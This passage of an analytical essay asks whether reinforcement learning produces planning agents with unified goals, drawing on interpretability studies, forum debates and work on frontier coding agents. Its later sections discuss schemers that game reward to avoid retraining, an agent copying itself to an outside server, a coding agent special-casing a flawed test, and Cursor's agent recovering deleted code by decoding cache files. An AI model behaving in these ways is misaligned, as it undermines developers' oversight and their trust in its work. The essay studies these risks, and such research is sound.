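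Leela's network is a less direct test of the planning claim than the Sokoban network, because it learned to reproduce the results of a tree search. It shows that a network can learn some look-ahead by imitating search. The Sokoban network had no search to imitate and developed its planning from reward.

Ruoss and colleagues trained a chess network that plays without explicit search, though it also learned from a program that searches. Jenner and colleagues note that it is similar to Leela's network in design and strength, and suggest that it may have learned to look ahead too. Its success therefore doesn't prove that heuristics are enough for good chess.

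### Was it the game or the network?

The Sokoban network learned to plan, while the maze network showed no clear sign of it. We can't tell from comparing the two studies whether the game or the network's design made the difference. Mistakes have far more severe consequences in Sokoban. The Sokoban network can also repeat a calculation and keep the result, and its channels line up with the squares of a board on which everything happens between neighbours. This design makes it unusually easy to draw a route one square at a time.

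The tests also differed. Mini and colleagues looked for the position of the cheese in the maze and studied how it affected the mouse. Bush and colleagues looked for the squares that the agent would visit later. A fair comparison would apply the same probes and edits to both networks.

Preliminary results suggest that feed-forward networks can form plans. Bush and colleagues trained one, with no memory and no repeated layers, on Sokoban. Probes could read the network's planned box pushes, and their accuracy rose over roughly the first ten of its 24 blocks. For the agent's own planned movements, accuracy kept rising until about the sixteenth block, as if the network first planned where the boxes should go and then how to get behind them. Editing the plans changed the agent's actions. Taufeeque and colleagues likewise reported in 2024 that a feed-forward network had a plan that influenced its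 actions.

These results count against Turner's view that maze training wouldn't produce search because search is too awkward to represent in a deep convolutional network. Search doesn't seem to require memory or repetition, but it may require depth. The feed-forward Sokoban network has 48 convolutional layers in its blocks for a board of 8 by 8 squares, whereas the maze network had 15 for mazes of up to 25 by 25. The Sokoban network has enough layers for a route to extend across the whole board.

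Bush and colleagues also trained the recurrent network on a small version of Pac-Man, where the agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. The probe that had worked for the agent's path in Sokoban found little. Another probe could predict which squares the agent would leave during the next 16 steps, and these squares often formed a path to a pill or an edible ghost. This suggests that the agent plans over a shorter distance than in Sokoban, but they didn't test whether editing these plans changed its behaviour. Like Sokoban, the game also has mistakes that the player can't undo, because a ghost can end an episode.

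A cleaner experiment would change one thing at a time. One group of agents would play ordinary Sokoban, and another would play the same levels with permission to pull boxes as well as push them. Pulling makes almost every mistake reversible without changing the boards or the goal. Half of each group would have the recurrent network and half would have the shallow feed-forward network from the maze study, with the same training algorithm, the same rewards and several random starting points for each combination. Researchers would then look for plans in all the agents by the same methods. The possible explanations predict different results:

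| Agents | If the game is what matters | If the network is what matters | If both are necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push and pull, feed-forward | No planning | No planning | No planning |
| Push and pull, recurrent | No planning | Planning | No planning |
| Push only, feed-forward | Planning | No planning | No planning |
| Push only, recurrent | Planning | Planning | Planning |

The two middle rows are the informative ones. The results from the deep feed-forward networks resemble the third row and favour the game as the explanation, but a shallow network might produce different results. To test how much depth matters, researchers could add feed-forward networks with 15, 30 and 48 layers. They would also have to compare agents that solve a similar share of levels, or they might mistake a network that had failed to learn the game for one that had learned it without planning.

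Real results would probably be less tidy than the table. Even when an agent can undo a wrong push by pulling, the mistake wastes steps, so planning would still bring some benefit. Researchers should measure how far ahead the plans reach and how much clearing those plans reduces performance. A gradual change in these measures would be more informative than a yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent plans.

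Even a perfect version of this experiment would test only the planning claim. Every Sokoban level has the same objective, to get the boxes onto the targets, so the agent never has to choose between that and another learned goal. A planner that pursued this goal in every situation would play Sokoban exactly like one that pursued a different goal elsewhere. To tell them apart, researchers would need an agent that had learned to plan for several goals, and situations in which those goals conflict.

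## Whether a planner ends up with one goal

The designer of a Sokoban level decides where the boxes should go, and the trained network plans accordingly. Users of language models can change the goal much more freely. They can ask for a plan to cut a factory's costs and, a minute later, one to raise its output regardless of cost. Paul Christiano based his objection to Soares on this freedom in the comments on Soares's 2023 post.

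Christiano considers a system that is good at working out which action would get the most X. If it can do the same for Y, it has a general method for predicting which actions lead to which outcomes, and its target comes from the question it is asked. Its skill at working out how to get X is then not evidence that it has X as a goal, or that it has any goal when no one is asking it a question.

One reply cited Soares's point that nobody can plan all of a long project in advance, so someone has to revise the plan as results come in. But the user can ask the model again after each result. The persistence then comes from the user, or from a short program that calls the model in a loop. Another participant pointed out that the model alone may have no target, while the model and the program together pursue one as persistently as any system Soares describes.

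Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher and forecaster, was happy to call this wanting. Like Soares, he treats wanting as a matter of degree, and he thinks language models already want things to some extent when they have suitable prompts and run inside such programs. He suggested that sceptics make the narrower claim that language models don't seem to have preferences about their training objective, or preferences that stay coherent over time, unless a prompt or program gives them some. He agreed with that claim and didn't think it contradicted his views.

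Christiano replied that this is a fine definition, but that little follows from it. If a system wants X only in the sense that it finds good, adaptable plans for X on request, people can change what it wants by changing the request. Arguments that AI is dangerous depend on people being unable to control or test what it wants. Showing that long tasks require the first, weaker kind of wanting therefore doesn't support conclusions about the second, stronger kind. This seems right, so the single-target claim needs its own argument.

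Another participant thought Christiano had changed the question from whether an AI can do X without wanting Y to whether it can do X without wanting anything. A person can work out how to destroy the world just to answer Christiano, without wanting to destroy it, but she answers because she wants other things. An AI that could answer sufficiently hard and varied questions would probably have goals too, possibly several, and answering questions needn't be the main one. One commenter argued that optimisation can be a useful subroutine without being the top-level loop. People can pursue almost any goal for as long as they like, but their whole lives don't serve a single objective.

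This disagreement is hard to turn into a prediction. One participant gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AIs would write novels that judges preferred, at least half the time, to a random novel from an American bookshop. If they did, he was 85% confident that an AI could do this while remaining about as tool-like as GPT-4. Someone replied that he had defined everything except "tool-like", which was what they disagreed about.

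### How a planner might merge its goals

If planning is a subroutine, something has to set its goals. Shard theorists think many contextual motives can keep doing this. In *Value Formation*, the AI safety researcher Thane Ruthenis argues that the planner would gradually take over this role.

He starts with an agent whose heuristics already earn perhaps half of the possible reward and supposes that training has just added a general search procedure. When given a problem, such as bringing one variable in the world model close to a certain value, the procedure returns the actions that should achieve this.

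Training can't simply make the new planner pursue reward, because the world model may not represent reward at all. Training also proceeds by small steps that each improve performance, and bypassing the heuristics would make the agent worse because they contain know-how that the world model lacks. Ruthenis therefore expects the heuristics to control the planner at first. They can determine which problems it works on, steer it away from certain plans or override its answer.

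The planner then studies the heuristics by imagining various situations, noting what each heuristic would do in them, and inferring what the heuristic is for. Once the agent has recorded that purpose in its world model, it can use it in planning before anything triggers the heuristic. Ruthenis gives the example of someone with a fear of spiders who accepts a bet to sleep in a haunted house. They go if spiders never cross their mind, because nothing triggers the fear. But if they know that they want to avoid spiders, they can first check whether the plan would expose them to any.

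Finally, the planner combines the purposes it has found. Suppose the delivery robot has learned to put parcels on desks and to ring the recipient when the desk is full. It might conclude that both habits are for getting parcels to people. If a recipient is working in the café, it will then take the parcel there instead of to the desk. But both habits also help empty the robot's tray, and a robot that settled on that purpose could tip the parcels into a bin. Ruthenis acknowledges that several final goals may fit the same heuristics, and that some of those goals may be disastrous even if the heuristics were harmless.

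He gives several reasons why an agent would merge its goals. An agent with many goals may undo its own work as it switches between them, a long list of goals takes longer to consult than a short one, and broad goals still apply where familiar cues are missing. However, he doesn't claim that everything must merge. A person's taste in fruit and their opinion of the Oxford comma may never interact. The order of experiences also matters, since someone who learns to love spiders from pictures before meeting real ones may end up with different values from someone who encounters both at the same time. Some heuristics might even block merging, which is how he explains people who stick to moral rules at the cost of consistency. An agent may therefore end up with fewer goals rather than a single one.

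Richard Ngo describes a similar process in *Value systematization* (2023). An agent *systematises* its values when it starts to represent them as special cases of a simpler and broader value. His clearest human example is utilitarianism, which replaces many moral intuitions with concern for total welfare. An AI that valued both emotional connections with people and appearing trustworthy might systematise these into the goal of gaining influence over people. One that valued obedience and human morality might end up doing what people would have wanted under ideal conditions.

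Ngo thinks simplicity pushes agents towards systematising, while *conservatism*, the tendency to keep existing values, works against it. Neural network training favours simple solutions, but it changes a network's values slowly. He expects early human-level AIs to be more conservative than people, because artificial networks have less need to economise on size and data than brains do. Values can also become narrower. If an AI that values resources in general trains only in environments where money is the only resource, it may end up valuing just money.

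Ngo calls the idea very speculative, and in 2023 he knew of no AI that had systematised even its beliefs in this high-level way. His nearest example was *grokking*, in which a network suddenly generalises much better long after its errors on the training data have stopped falling. The arithmetic models that Nikankin and colleagues tracked made no such jump before training ended. Elliott and colleagues' cheese-seeking mouse replaced a mixture of two tendencies with a single one, but only because its training levels kept penalising the mixture.

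### Why would an agent give up its old goals?

Ruthenis himself soon raised a serious objection to this kind of account. In a comment on Ngo's post, he asked why an agent that cares about X, Y and Z would rewrite itself to care about some W that explains all three. It could use W as a shortcut and still check its plans against X, Y and Z. Someone who loves Alice and Bob may work to improve the economy for their sake without coming to value the economy in itself. For the shortcut to replace the original values, the agent would need a separate desire to systematise, strong enough to overpower them. Ruthenis could still imagine training producing that desire, but he now preferred a simpler explanation of the human cases, which is that people reason more abstractly to save effort and then forget that the abstract goal was only a means.

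Ngo answered that the old values often aren't clear enough to keep. If two moral rules conflict and there is no stated priority between them, an agent that keeps both has no settled way to choose. He expects highly capable minds to notice such gaps and repair them. Others in the discussion doubted that the repair has to be a broader value. People often go with whichever consideration feels stronger at the time, and an agent could also add an exception stating which rule wins in that kind of case. Chess players improve partly by learning ever finer exceptions to the principles they started with.

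Turner objected to *Value Formation* for a different reason. He did not see why heuristics would lose control to the planner, and thought the planner probably came from heuristics directing the planning machinery. One defender of shard theory went further and denied that there is a separate planner. On this view, planning happens when shards receive their own outputs as inputs, much as a language model writes a long answer by repeatedly predicting the next word. Ruthenis said he was making a fairly strong assumption that the planner is separate. The Sokoban network is some evidence against him, because its planner consists of local rules acting together, and researchers found no separate component that takes a problem and returns a plan. But its designers never trained it on a variety of goals, and such training might favour a more general planner.

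The two sides also disagree about people. The same defender of shard theory bet that few children who start out with values such as not killing, cheering people up and being a good friend abandon them when they become reflective adults, even if they are philosophically minded. He thought most people who adopt utilitarianism still make nearly all their decisions by the same situational habits as before.

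Ruthenis replied that such people don't take their ideologies seriously. He pointed to rationalists and effective altruists, who try to act on abstract conclusions, and expected superintelligent systems to do so more thoroughly. The defender doubted that even these groups replace their old motives, and suspected they mostly add new justifications. Neither side offered data. Ngo also warns against relying too much on human morality as a model, since people rarely feel an urge to systematise their taste in food.

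Motives can restrain one another without merging. Turner describes a kind man who becomes abusive only in a particular holiday home. If he knows this about himself, the values that guide him elsewhere will keep him away from the house and make him try to get rid of the problem. His motives have become better coordinated, and one of them may eventually disappear, but he hasn't derived them all from a single goal.

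### What coherence theorems show

Ruthenis's worry about agents that undo their own work resembles a family of results called *coherence theorems*. In the best known, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences between gambles satisfy four conditions of consistency, its choices are the same as if it gave each outcome x a number u(x), called a *utility*, and chose the gamble with the highest expected utility,

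Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability of outcome xᵢ. One condition is that the preferences don't go round in a circle. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a penny for each swap and end up with what it had at the start, three pence poorer.

The theorem is about an agent's choices, so it leaves open whether the agent calculates utilities or follows rules that produce the same choices. It also lets utilities depend on anything, including the circumstances and the agent's own actions. The standard objection is that any behaviour then maximises some utility function. For example, the rule robot that keeps turning left into a dead end counts as a perfect maximiser if we assign a utility of 1 to the exact sequence of actions it takes and 0 to every other sequence.

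Coherence is informative only if we restrict what the agent may care about. Suppose that the robot's utility can depend only on the parcels it delivers and the electricity it uses. One rule sends it to the charger when its battery is below 20%, and another sends it out with parcels when the battery is above 20%. The robot charges to 21%, leaves, drops below 20% in the corridor and turns back. It repeats this all day without delivering anything. No permitted utility function can justify this behaviour unless it treats deliveries as worthless.

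Training would penalise this behaviour, and one way to stop it is to compare the value of parcels and charge on a single scale. Adding a third rule, that the robot stays plugged in until its battery reaches 80%, would also work. Training therefore does push towards coherence, but a better set of rules can satisfy that pressure, which acts only on conflicts that come up in training. Turner similarly suggests treating utility as a yardstick for trade-offs that can vary with context, rather than as something the agent tries to maximise everywhere.

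### Which motives does training select?

Ruthenis and Ngo try to describe what happens inside an agent. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris instead ask which motives would lead an AI to behave in ways that make training strengthen those motives. They analyse *cognitive patterns*, which are computations inside the AI that influence its actions. They call a pattern *fit* to the extent that the behaviour it produces causes it to have influence in deployment, when the AI is doing real work.

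Their main example is a coding agent. In each training episode, the reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model, which is a second network that grades the work. The central path through their causal graph runs roughly like this:

code → tests passed and grade → reward → influence in deployment → long-term power → long-term goals

Reinforcement gives more influence to motives that lead to reward. To estimate a motive's fitness, one finds its target on the graph and checks whether pursuing that target would also increase the motive's influence in deployment. The result can depend on what the AI is able to do. Suppose an agent wants a high number in the log file that records its rewards. If it can't edit the file, it has to pass the tests, and training strengthens the motive. If it can edit the file without changing the reward that training uses, it may do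 that instead, in which case training doesn't strengthen the motive.

Three kinds of motive can be maximally fit in this simplified picture. *Fitness-seekers* want influence in deployment for its own sake, or want something that directly causes it, such as reward. *Schemers* want something that influence would help them achieve later, such as many paperclips in the distant future, so they seek reward as a means. A *kludge* is a mix of narrower motives, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model, whose strengths happen to produce the behaviour that earns the most reward.

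### One coding agent, three explanations

Suppose the agent must write a date-handling function, and one of the ten tests wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year. Correct code passes nine tests, while code with an exception for 1900 passes all ten. If the reward model gives each version 4 points, the correct code earns 13 in total and the code with the exception earns 14.

A reward-seeker adds the exception because it wants the extra point. A schemer adds it because a high reward makes its goals more likely to survive training. An agent with a patchwork of motives adds it because it likes to see tests pass. All three can write identical code and receive identical training updates. An agent that wanted only to write correct code would earn less reward, so training would work against the motive the developers presumably intended.

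The agents behave differently when reward, influence and habit favour different actions. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest creating such a case with an "honest test", in which developers credibly promise high reward for doing something harmful or useless, such as sabotaging the function. Such a case might also arise in deployment, if an agent could copy itself to an outside server.

| Motive | The flawed test in training | A credible offer of high reward for sabotage | A chance to copy itself in deployment |
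|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Adds the exception | Accepts, even if developers will then retrain it | Probably ignores it unless copying would bring reward |
| Influence in deployment | Adds the exception | Refuses, to avoid being retrained | Probably avoids anything that could get it withdrawn |
| A long-term goal | Adds the exception | Probably refuses, for the same reason | May take it, if the benefit to its goal outweighs the risk |
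| A patchwork | Adds the exception | Depends on which motives the offer triggers | Depends on its motives, and may just carry on coding |

Even these tests could mislead. Training that gives correct code a lower reward might change the agent's beliefs rather than its motives, so that it comes to think the developers want an exception for 1900. Such an agent would stop adding exceptions once someone convinced it that the developers didn't want them, whereas a reward-seeker would stop only if exceptions no longer earned reward.

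Developers can add another round of selection by using honest tests and other checks to decide which version of a model to release. This should work against reward-seekers and some patchworks, but it may not work against schemers, whose goals give them a reason to pass and be deployed. Schemers may still reveal themselves if they can't tell a real opportunity from a trap.

A schemer needn't have the same goal in every situation. Mallen and Shlegeris cite Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus, which rarely schemes, but has done so for animal welfare in some contexts and to avoid harm in others. It may care about both throughout, so this doesn't prove that its goals change. Still, a goal can extend far beyond the episode without being the agent's only goal, so evidence that an agent has such a goal doesn't by itself show that it has only one.

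### What breaks the tie

If several motives produce the same behaviour in training, rewarding that behaviour can't favour one over the others. Mallen and Shlegeris compare the process to Bayesian inference, in which evidence changes the odds between hypotheses only if they predict different things. Suppose, for illustration, that the starting odds are 80 for wanting to write correct code, 10 for a patchwork, 6 for fitness-seeking and 4 for scheming. If training multiplies the odds of the last three by four, the probabilities become 50%, 25%, 15% and 10%. Training has made the developers' intended motive less likely, though still the most likely of the four, and has left the relative odds of the other three unchanged.

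The outcome therefore depends heavily on what makes some motives more likely than others to begin with:

- **Simplicity** may favour fitness-seekers and schemers, because one general motive can produce the right behaviour in every context.
- **Speed** may favour a patchwork. A schemer has to reason from its distant goal to the need for reward, while a narrow habit can act at once.
- **The starting point** matters because a language model has already learned from human text. Many models probably finish reinforcement learning without ever trying certain ways of exploiting the reward, so they stay closer to what they were before.

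There is also a counting argument for expecting schemers, since a huge number of long-term goals would lead to the same behaviour. But a schemer that only needs to seek reward in training might gradually lose its original goal and become a reward-seeker.

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, makes a stronger version of the argument from simplicity. He holds that a compact proxy could match reward almost perfectly in training, and that we can probably rule out a collection of computations that each apply in particular situations. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* quotes this passage but argues for the opposite conclusion. The maze network that was drawn to both the cheese and the corner suggests that Wentworth's claim is too strong, at least for small networks. A simple goal also doesn't guarantee a simple agent. Ngo points out that pursuing a value like total welfare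 may require more complicated strategies, so the agent as a whole might be no simpler than one with several narrow values.

Mallen and Shlegeris give a reason to doubt that a patchwork can be very fine-grained. In a new training environment, an agent may have no suitable habit but still know what would earn reward. Each time this happens, training strengthens whatever general motive leads it to use that knowledge. But many different tasks may share a few incentives. If developers use the same five kinds of reward for a million coding tasks, five motives could be enough.

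They also admit that their model does not deal well with a version of Turner's point about exploration. An agent penalised early on for a crude trick may never try a subtler version that would have earned more reward, so the fittest motive may not be the one that training produces.

In May 2026 Mallen added that the model leaves out reflection and deliberation, which might be the main source of an AI's motives. He noted that much of what people want comes from culture rather than from what natural selection rewarded in their ancestors. He expects something similar in AIs once they are stable enough to build on their own and each other's thinking, but thought that at the time they still tended to become incoherent in very long contexts. An agent could therefore leave training with many separate motives and merge some of them later, as Ruthenis and Ngo describe, even though training never rewarded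 it for doing so.

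## What carries over to agents built from language models

Langosco's mouse started with random weights and learned everything it could do from reward in one kind of maze. A frontier coding agent starts as a model already trained on an enormous amount of human writing. It then trains on many kinds of task, often receives reward only at the end of a long attempt, and can write pages of reasoning before it acts. Each of these differences affects which conclusions from the small agents also hold for coding agents.

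### Starting from human text

A language model first learns to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in text that people have written. In this stage, called *pretraining*, the algorithm tries to maximise

Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁),

where wₜ is the token at position t. The earlier tokens come from the text, so the model's own predictions never change what it has to predict next. Suppose a story continues with the robot turning left at the blocked door. A right turn might have led to a more predictable story, but the algorithm can't credit the model for that, because the story is already written. Pretraining is in this sense blind to consequences. In reinforcement learning, the model's actions help to create the situations it faces later, and the final reward strengthens the actions that led to it.

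This contrast is the basis of a May 2026 argument about how AI agents will change. A model that only imitates text may imitate someone who seeks power, but its training gives it no reason to seek power itself. As developers add reinforcement learning, the model should increasingly choose actions for their results, and power helps to achieve most results. The size of the effect should depend on how much of the training is reinforcement learning, how long the tasks are and how much general problem-solving they require. Length matters because an action in a very short task has few later consequences to learn from, and general problem-solving matters because without it a habit of weighing consequences might stay within one kind of task.

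The mouse was trained entirely by reinforcement learning, yet it didn't become an agent that pursued one outcome by any available means. Its task was narrow and needed little look-ahead, so this result can fit the argument, but only if the kind of task matters much more than the share of reinforcement learning in training. The CoinRun agent also complicates the argument, because its training algorithm responded to consequences but the agent seems to have learned a rule for running right.

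On this argument, pretraining may also protect against these changes for a while, because it shapes the network first. Brown and Young found a similar effect in their maze agents. When the objects in two successive training stages shared a feature, such as being red, the agents valued that feature more and learned to value the new object's other feature much less. Their existing preference already led them to the reward, so a new preference would have helped less. If motives learned from text behave in the same way, reinforcement learning may reuse many of them. But the maze experiment used reward in both stages, so it doesn't show how long motives learned by predicting text would last.

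### Byrnes on imitation and ruthlessness

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who mainly studies brain-like AI, argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) that an AI could accomplish impressive feats in only two ways: by searching for actions that lead to outcomes it wants, or by imitating people. He expects reinforcement learning and planning algorithms to produce ruthless agents by default, because these methods look for whatever scores well. Such an agent might treat a rule against lying as a rule against getting caught. An AI that imitates people picks up their restraint as well as their faults.

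Byrnes thinks today's language models are mostly imitators. *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026) uses a made-up example to measure each training stage's contribution in bits, where each bit doubles the chance of success. Suppose a random network would complete a task once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts, pretraining raises its success rate to 0.1%, and reinforcement learning raises it to 90%. Pretraining then supplies log₂(10⁹⁷) ≈ 322 bits, and reinforcement learning supplies log₂(900) ≈ 10. Byrnes estimates that even if reinforcement learning used half the computation, it might provide only 0.01% of the information, because a model can learn far less from each token of a rewarded attempt than from each token of human text.

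Counting bits of information is a reasonable way to compare where the model's abilities came from, but a poor way to measure what controls its goals. As one reader pointed out, knowing which pastry a bakery is famous for takes information but has no bearing on alignment. Goals may need very little information, since ten bits are enough to pick one out of about a thousand if the model can already represent them all.

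Byrnes replied that pretraining supplies goals as well as facts. A model that continues "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat has learned something goal-like, which it can act on once it has tools. This seems right, and it makes the starting point very different from the mouse's. Reward had to create the mouse's attraction to cheese, but in a language model, reward can strengthen one of many motives the model has already learned from people.

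He expects further reinforcement learning to weaken the decency that models get from imitation, and he thinks it's a bad sign that the comparatively small amount used so far already causes obvious problems. He also thinks that any AI able to go far beyond human knowledge will have to rely on learning from consequences. One reader objected that a language model might become a planner yet keep human-like goals, because it would still be building on imitation.

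### How much reinforcement learning agents now receive

Companies rarely publish the share of computation that goes into reinforcement learning, though it has clearly grown. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes 2018 to 2023 as an era of growing pretraining, followed by a shift to reinforcement learning. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* still put spending on reinforcement learning well below spending on pretraining. By January 2026, the same firm's *RL Environments and RL for Science* reported that OpenAI had built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o. If so, 18 months of improvement came from training done after that model was pretrained.

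Demand for training data moved in the same direction. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reported that the data supplier Scale AI was working mostly on reinforcement learning. This does not show how much computation went into reinforcement learning. Byrnes suggests a 20% share, but he took that figure from a reader who had asked an AI model to estimate it, and he says the true share could be above 50%.

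The most specific published figure comes from Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, which attributes 85% of the computation used to train its coding agent to training that Cursor added to an open model, Kimi K2.5. The added training includes further pretraining as well as reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning's share is below 85% by an unknown amount. At least some current agents could therefore be much further from pure imitation than the models of early 2025. The share of computation doesn't show how far their goals have changed, for the reason that Byrnes's calculation illustrates.

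### Many tasks, marked in the same way

A Procgen agent learns one game, while frontier agents train on a wide range of tasks. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, tested how much training in one environment improves performance in others. They trained language models separately in five environments and tested every model in all five: online shopping, answering questions with a search engine, a crafting game, household tasks and a small gridworld. The models with 7 billion parameters gained an average of 41 points in the environment where they had trained and 3 points in the others. Training in the gridworld reduced the shopping score from 29 to 10.

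Skills carried over much better within an environment. After training only on easy shopping tasks, a model of the same size improved from 17 to 78 points on hard ones. This pattern fits the idea that reward strengthens behaviour in particular contexts. But the environments also have different commands and require different knowledge, and even an agent with one general goal would struggle if it didn't know the commands. Xi and colleagues got the best overall balance by mixing the environments. Their results suggest that variety broadens an agent's skills, but don't show whether it also gives the agent a single goal.

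LawrenceC argued that varied training tasks should remove accidental clues like the coin's position, but variety can't remove a clue that every task shares. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many artificial tasks as its predecessor. In one type, the agent has to rebuild a feature deleted from a program, and automatic tests determine the reward. Cursor found that the agent sometimes recovered the missing information instead of working it out. Once it decoded a leftover cache file to find a deleted function's signature, and once it decompiled Java code to reconstruct an outside library's interface.

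These shortcuts earned reward during training, so they aren't cases of goal misgeneralization, and the agent may have treated them as legitimate ways to do the job. But as with the flawed leap-year test, a reward based only on tests favours an agent that passes them. Training on more such tasks would strengthen the pursuit of the wrong target, unlike adding mazes with misplaced cheese, which weakened it.

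### Reward at the end of a long attempt

Many language-model agents train without the critic that PPO uses. Their algorithm, GRPO, makes several attempts at the same task and compares the final rewards. In its usual form, attempt i receives the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards,

and the algorithm applies it to everything the agent wrote in that attempt. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Every action in the successful attempts gets an advantage of 1.73, and every action in the failed ones gets −0.58. A pointless detour on the way to success receives as much credit as the decisive step, though other attempts may correct this later.

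If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from them. An agent that completes a task 1% of the time will fail all eight attempts in 92% of its groups. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) reports an extreme example in which about 0.2% of attempts were usable for training when only the final outcome was rewarded, compared with about 95% when partial credit was given. Turner's point that training can strengthen only what the agent tries therefore matters a great deal for long tasks, even when the agent starts with human knowledge.

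Developers respond by giving feedback closer to the actions it concerns. Attempts by Cursor's model Composer 2.5 can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so one call to a nonexistent tool hardly affects the final reward. Cursor inserts a hint at the point of the mistake, records how the hint changes the model's probabilities, and trains the model to produce similar probabilities without it. *PivotRL* (2026) describes a method that starts from recorded attempts and, on coding tasks, performs about as well as full-length reinforcement learning with a quarter as many new turns. NVIDIA used it to train its model Nemotron-3-Super. Training on a long task can therefore consist largely of feedback on short parts of it, so we can infer little about what training strengthens from the task's length alone.

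Feedback on an agent's individual steps doesn't necessarily correct its objective. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the evidence for models that grade each step comes mainly from mathematics, where a grader can check each step in isolation. Nobody has shown that these models detect when an agent is taking sensible steps towards the wrong objective.

### What long attempts teach

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared a language model with 4 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning. They put both versions in the same situations and scored the next action each one chose. In FrozenLake, a game about crossing ice without falling into holes, they could calculate each action's value exactly. In a coding task, they scored actions by the share of tests the code passed.

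The trained version chose the better action in only 42.8% of situations in FrozenLake and 46.8% in coding. When the researchers inserted a mistake just before the choice, these figures rose to 65.7% and 67.3%. After those mistakes, the trained version completed the coding task 38.5% of the time, compared with 22.9% for the original. Its advantage also grew later in the attempt, and shrank or disappeared when the agent had few turns.

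This is good evidence for part of Soares's argument, because rewarding whole attempts did make the agent better at overcoming obstacles. It doesn't show that the agent had learned to search. Zhu and colleagues also found that, on command-line tasks, most of the trained model's individual actions were plausible outputs of the original model. Yet the trained model gave its own successful attempts, including the written reasoning, about 10⁹⁹ (e²²⁸) times as much probability as the original did.

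Improvements at each step can make such a difference because they multiply, as with the StarCraft glitch. Byrnes points out that if a model's chance of getting each of 20 steps right rose from 10% to 95%, the model would begin to solve a problem it had almost never solved, even if every step were familiar. The gains are therefore as compatible with more reliable heuristics as with better planning.

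*RL in Name Only?* goes further and questions how much reinforcement learning is involved in training language models. It argues that training usually treats the text so far as the whole situation, which makes the decision problem too simple to need full reinforcement learning. Training on final outcomes can indeed resemble training a model to imitate its own successful attempts. But an agent that uses tools also has to respond to results it didn't write, and the outcome still determines which attempts it learns to repeat.

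### Time to think and plans in words

The maze network ran through 15 layers before each move and kept no memory between moves. A language model also has a fixed number of layers, but it runs through them again for every token and can read what it has already written. A model with 60 layers that writes 1,000 tokens before acting can run up to 60,000 layers in sequence. Only a token passes from the end of one pass to the start of the next, which limits what the model can carry forward, but it still has far more room for search than the maze network had. The lack of clear route planning in the maze network is therefore almost no evidence about language models.

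Reinforcement learning seems to teach models to use this time. In *How well does RL scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord concludes that most of its benefit comes from longer reasoning, and that the improvement is smaller when the length stays the same. He estimates that it takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much reasoning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replies that the data are limited and that reinforcement learning also lets models solve some tasks they could not have solved before, however long they reasoned. Neither piece shows whether models spend the time comparing plans or applying more rules.

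Language-model agents sometimes compare their options in visible text. A coding agent may write that it could repair a function, replace a library or change a test. It may then write down what it predicts each option would break, and choose the repair. If that text influences the choice, the agent is planning in Bush and colleagues' sense.

In *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, Men, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied where the ability to plan comes from by training language models in artificial worlds where items combine according to recipes. Models that wrote down how each action would change the world did better on long tasks than models that went straight to the next action. Practising individual steps wasn't enough, but adding a few long examples to pretraining helped considerably. Reinforcement learning worked only when pretraining had given the model enough to build on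 and the model couldn't already plan well enough. The Sokoban network learned to plan from reward alone, but in language models some of the planning may come from text, and reinforcement learning may make it more reliable.

Written plans are also easy to redirect, since a user can change the objective by writing one sentence. This fits Christiano's point about planning on request, but something must still determine which options the model writes down and which instructions it follows.

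A model's written reasoning may also leave out part of the calculation. Byrnes takes the readability of models' reasoning as evidence that reinforcement learning hasn't transformed them, since the reward usually doesn't depend on how the reasoning is written. A reader replied that language models have to carry intermediate results forward in words, so their reasoning can stay readable while the judgments behind it change. That objection seems fair. Researchers can look for search in readable reasoning, but they still have to test whether changing the written plan changes the action.

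### Does a longer episode produce a longer-term goal?

Even if long tasks produce planning, the agent might care only about what happens before the task ends. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who studies AI risk, considers this possibility in his report *Scheming AIs*. If each episode lasts a month, training can penalise an agent for ignoring what happens three weeks later, but it can't respond to what happens in ten years. An agent that gives up some of this month's reward for a benefit in ten years will do worse in training, unless it pursues reward now to keep its long-term goal. The same argument applies to five-minute episodes.

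Carlsmith still thinks longer episodes make a goal that extends beyond the episode somewhat more likely. An agent trained for a month at a time will be more practised at predicting distant consequences and more used to attending to them, so less would have to change for it to care about what happens after the month. He admits that part of this is a hazy intuition. He also notes that a month is long enough for some dangerous behaviour, since an agent that wants reward within the month could support an attempt to seize control of the reward process if it would gain from this before the month ends.

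Developers might also create longer-term goals deliberately. A company that wants an AI to maximise next year's profit can't run thousands of year-long episodes, but it could reward shorter pieces of work that seem likely to raise profits later. The AI might then learn to pursue profits, or only to impress the evaluators. Evaluators may also struggle to tell a plan to succeed honestly from one that causes great harm along the way, and so could reinforce the wrong long-term goal.

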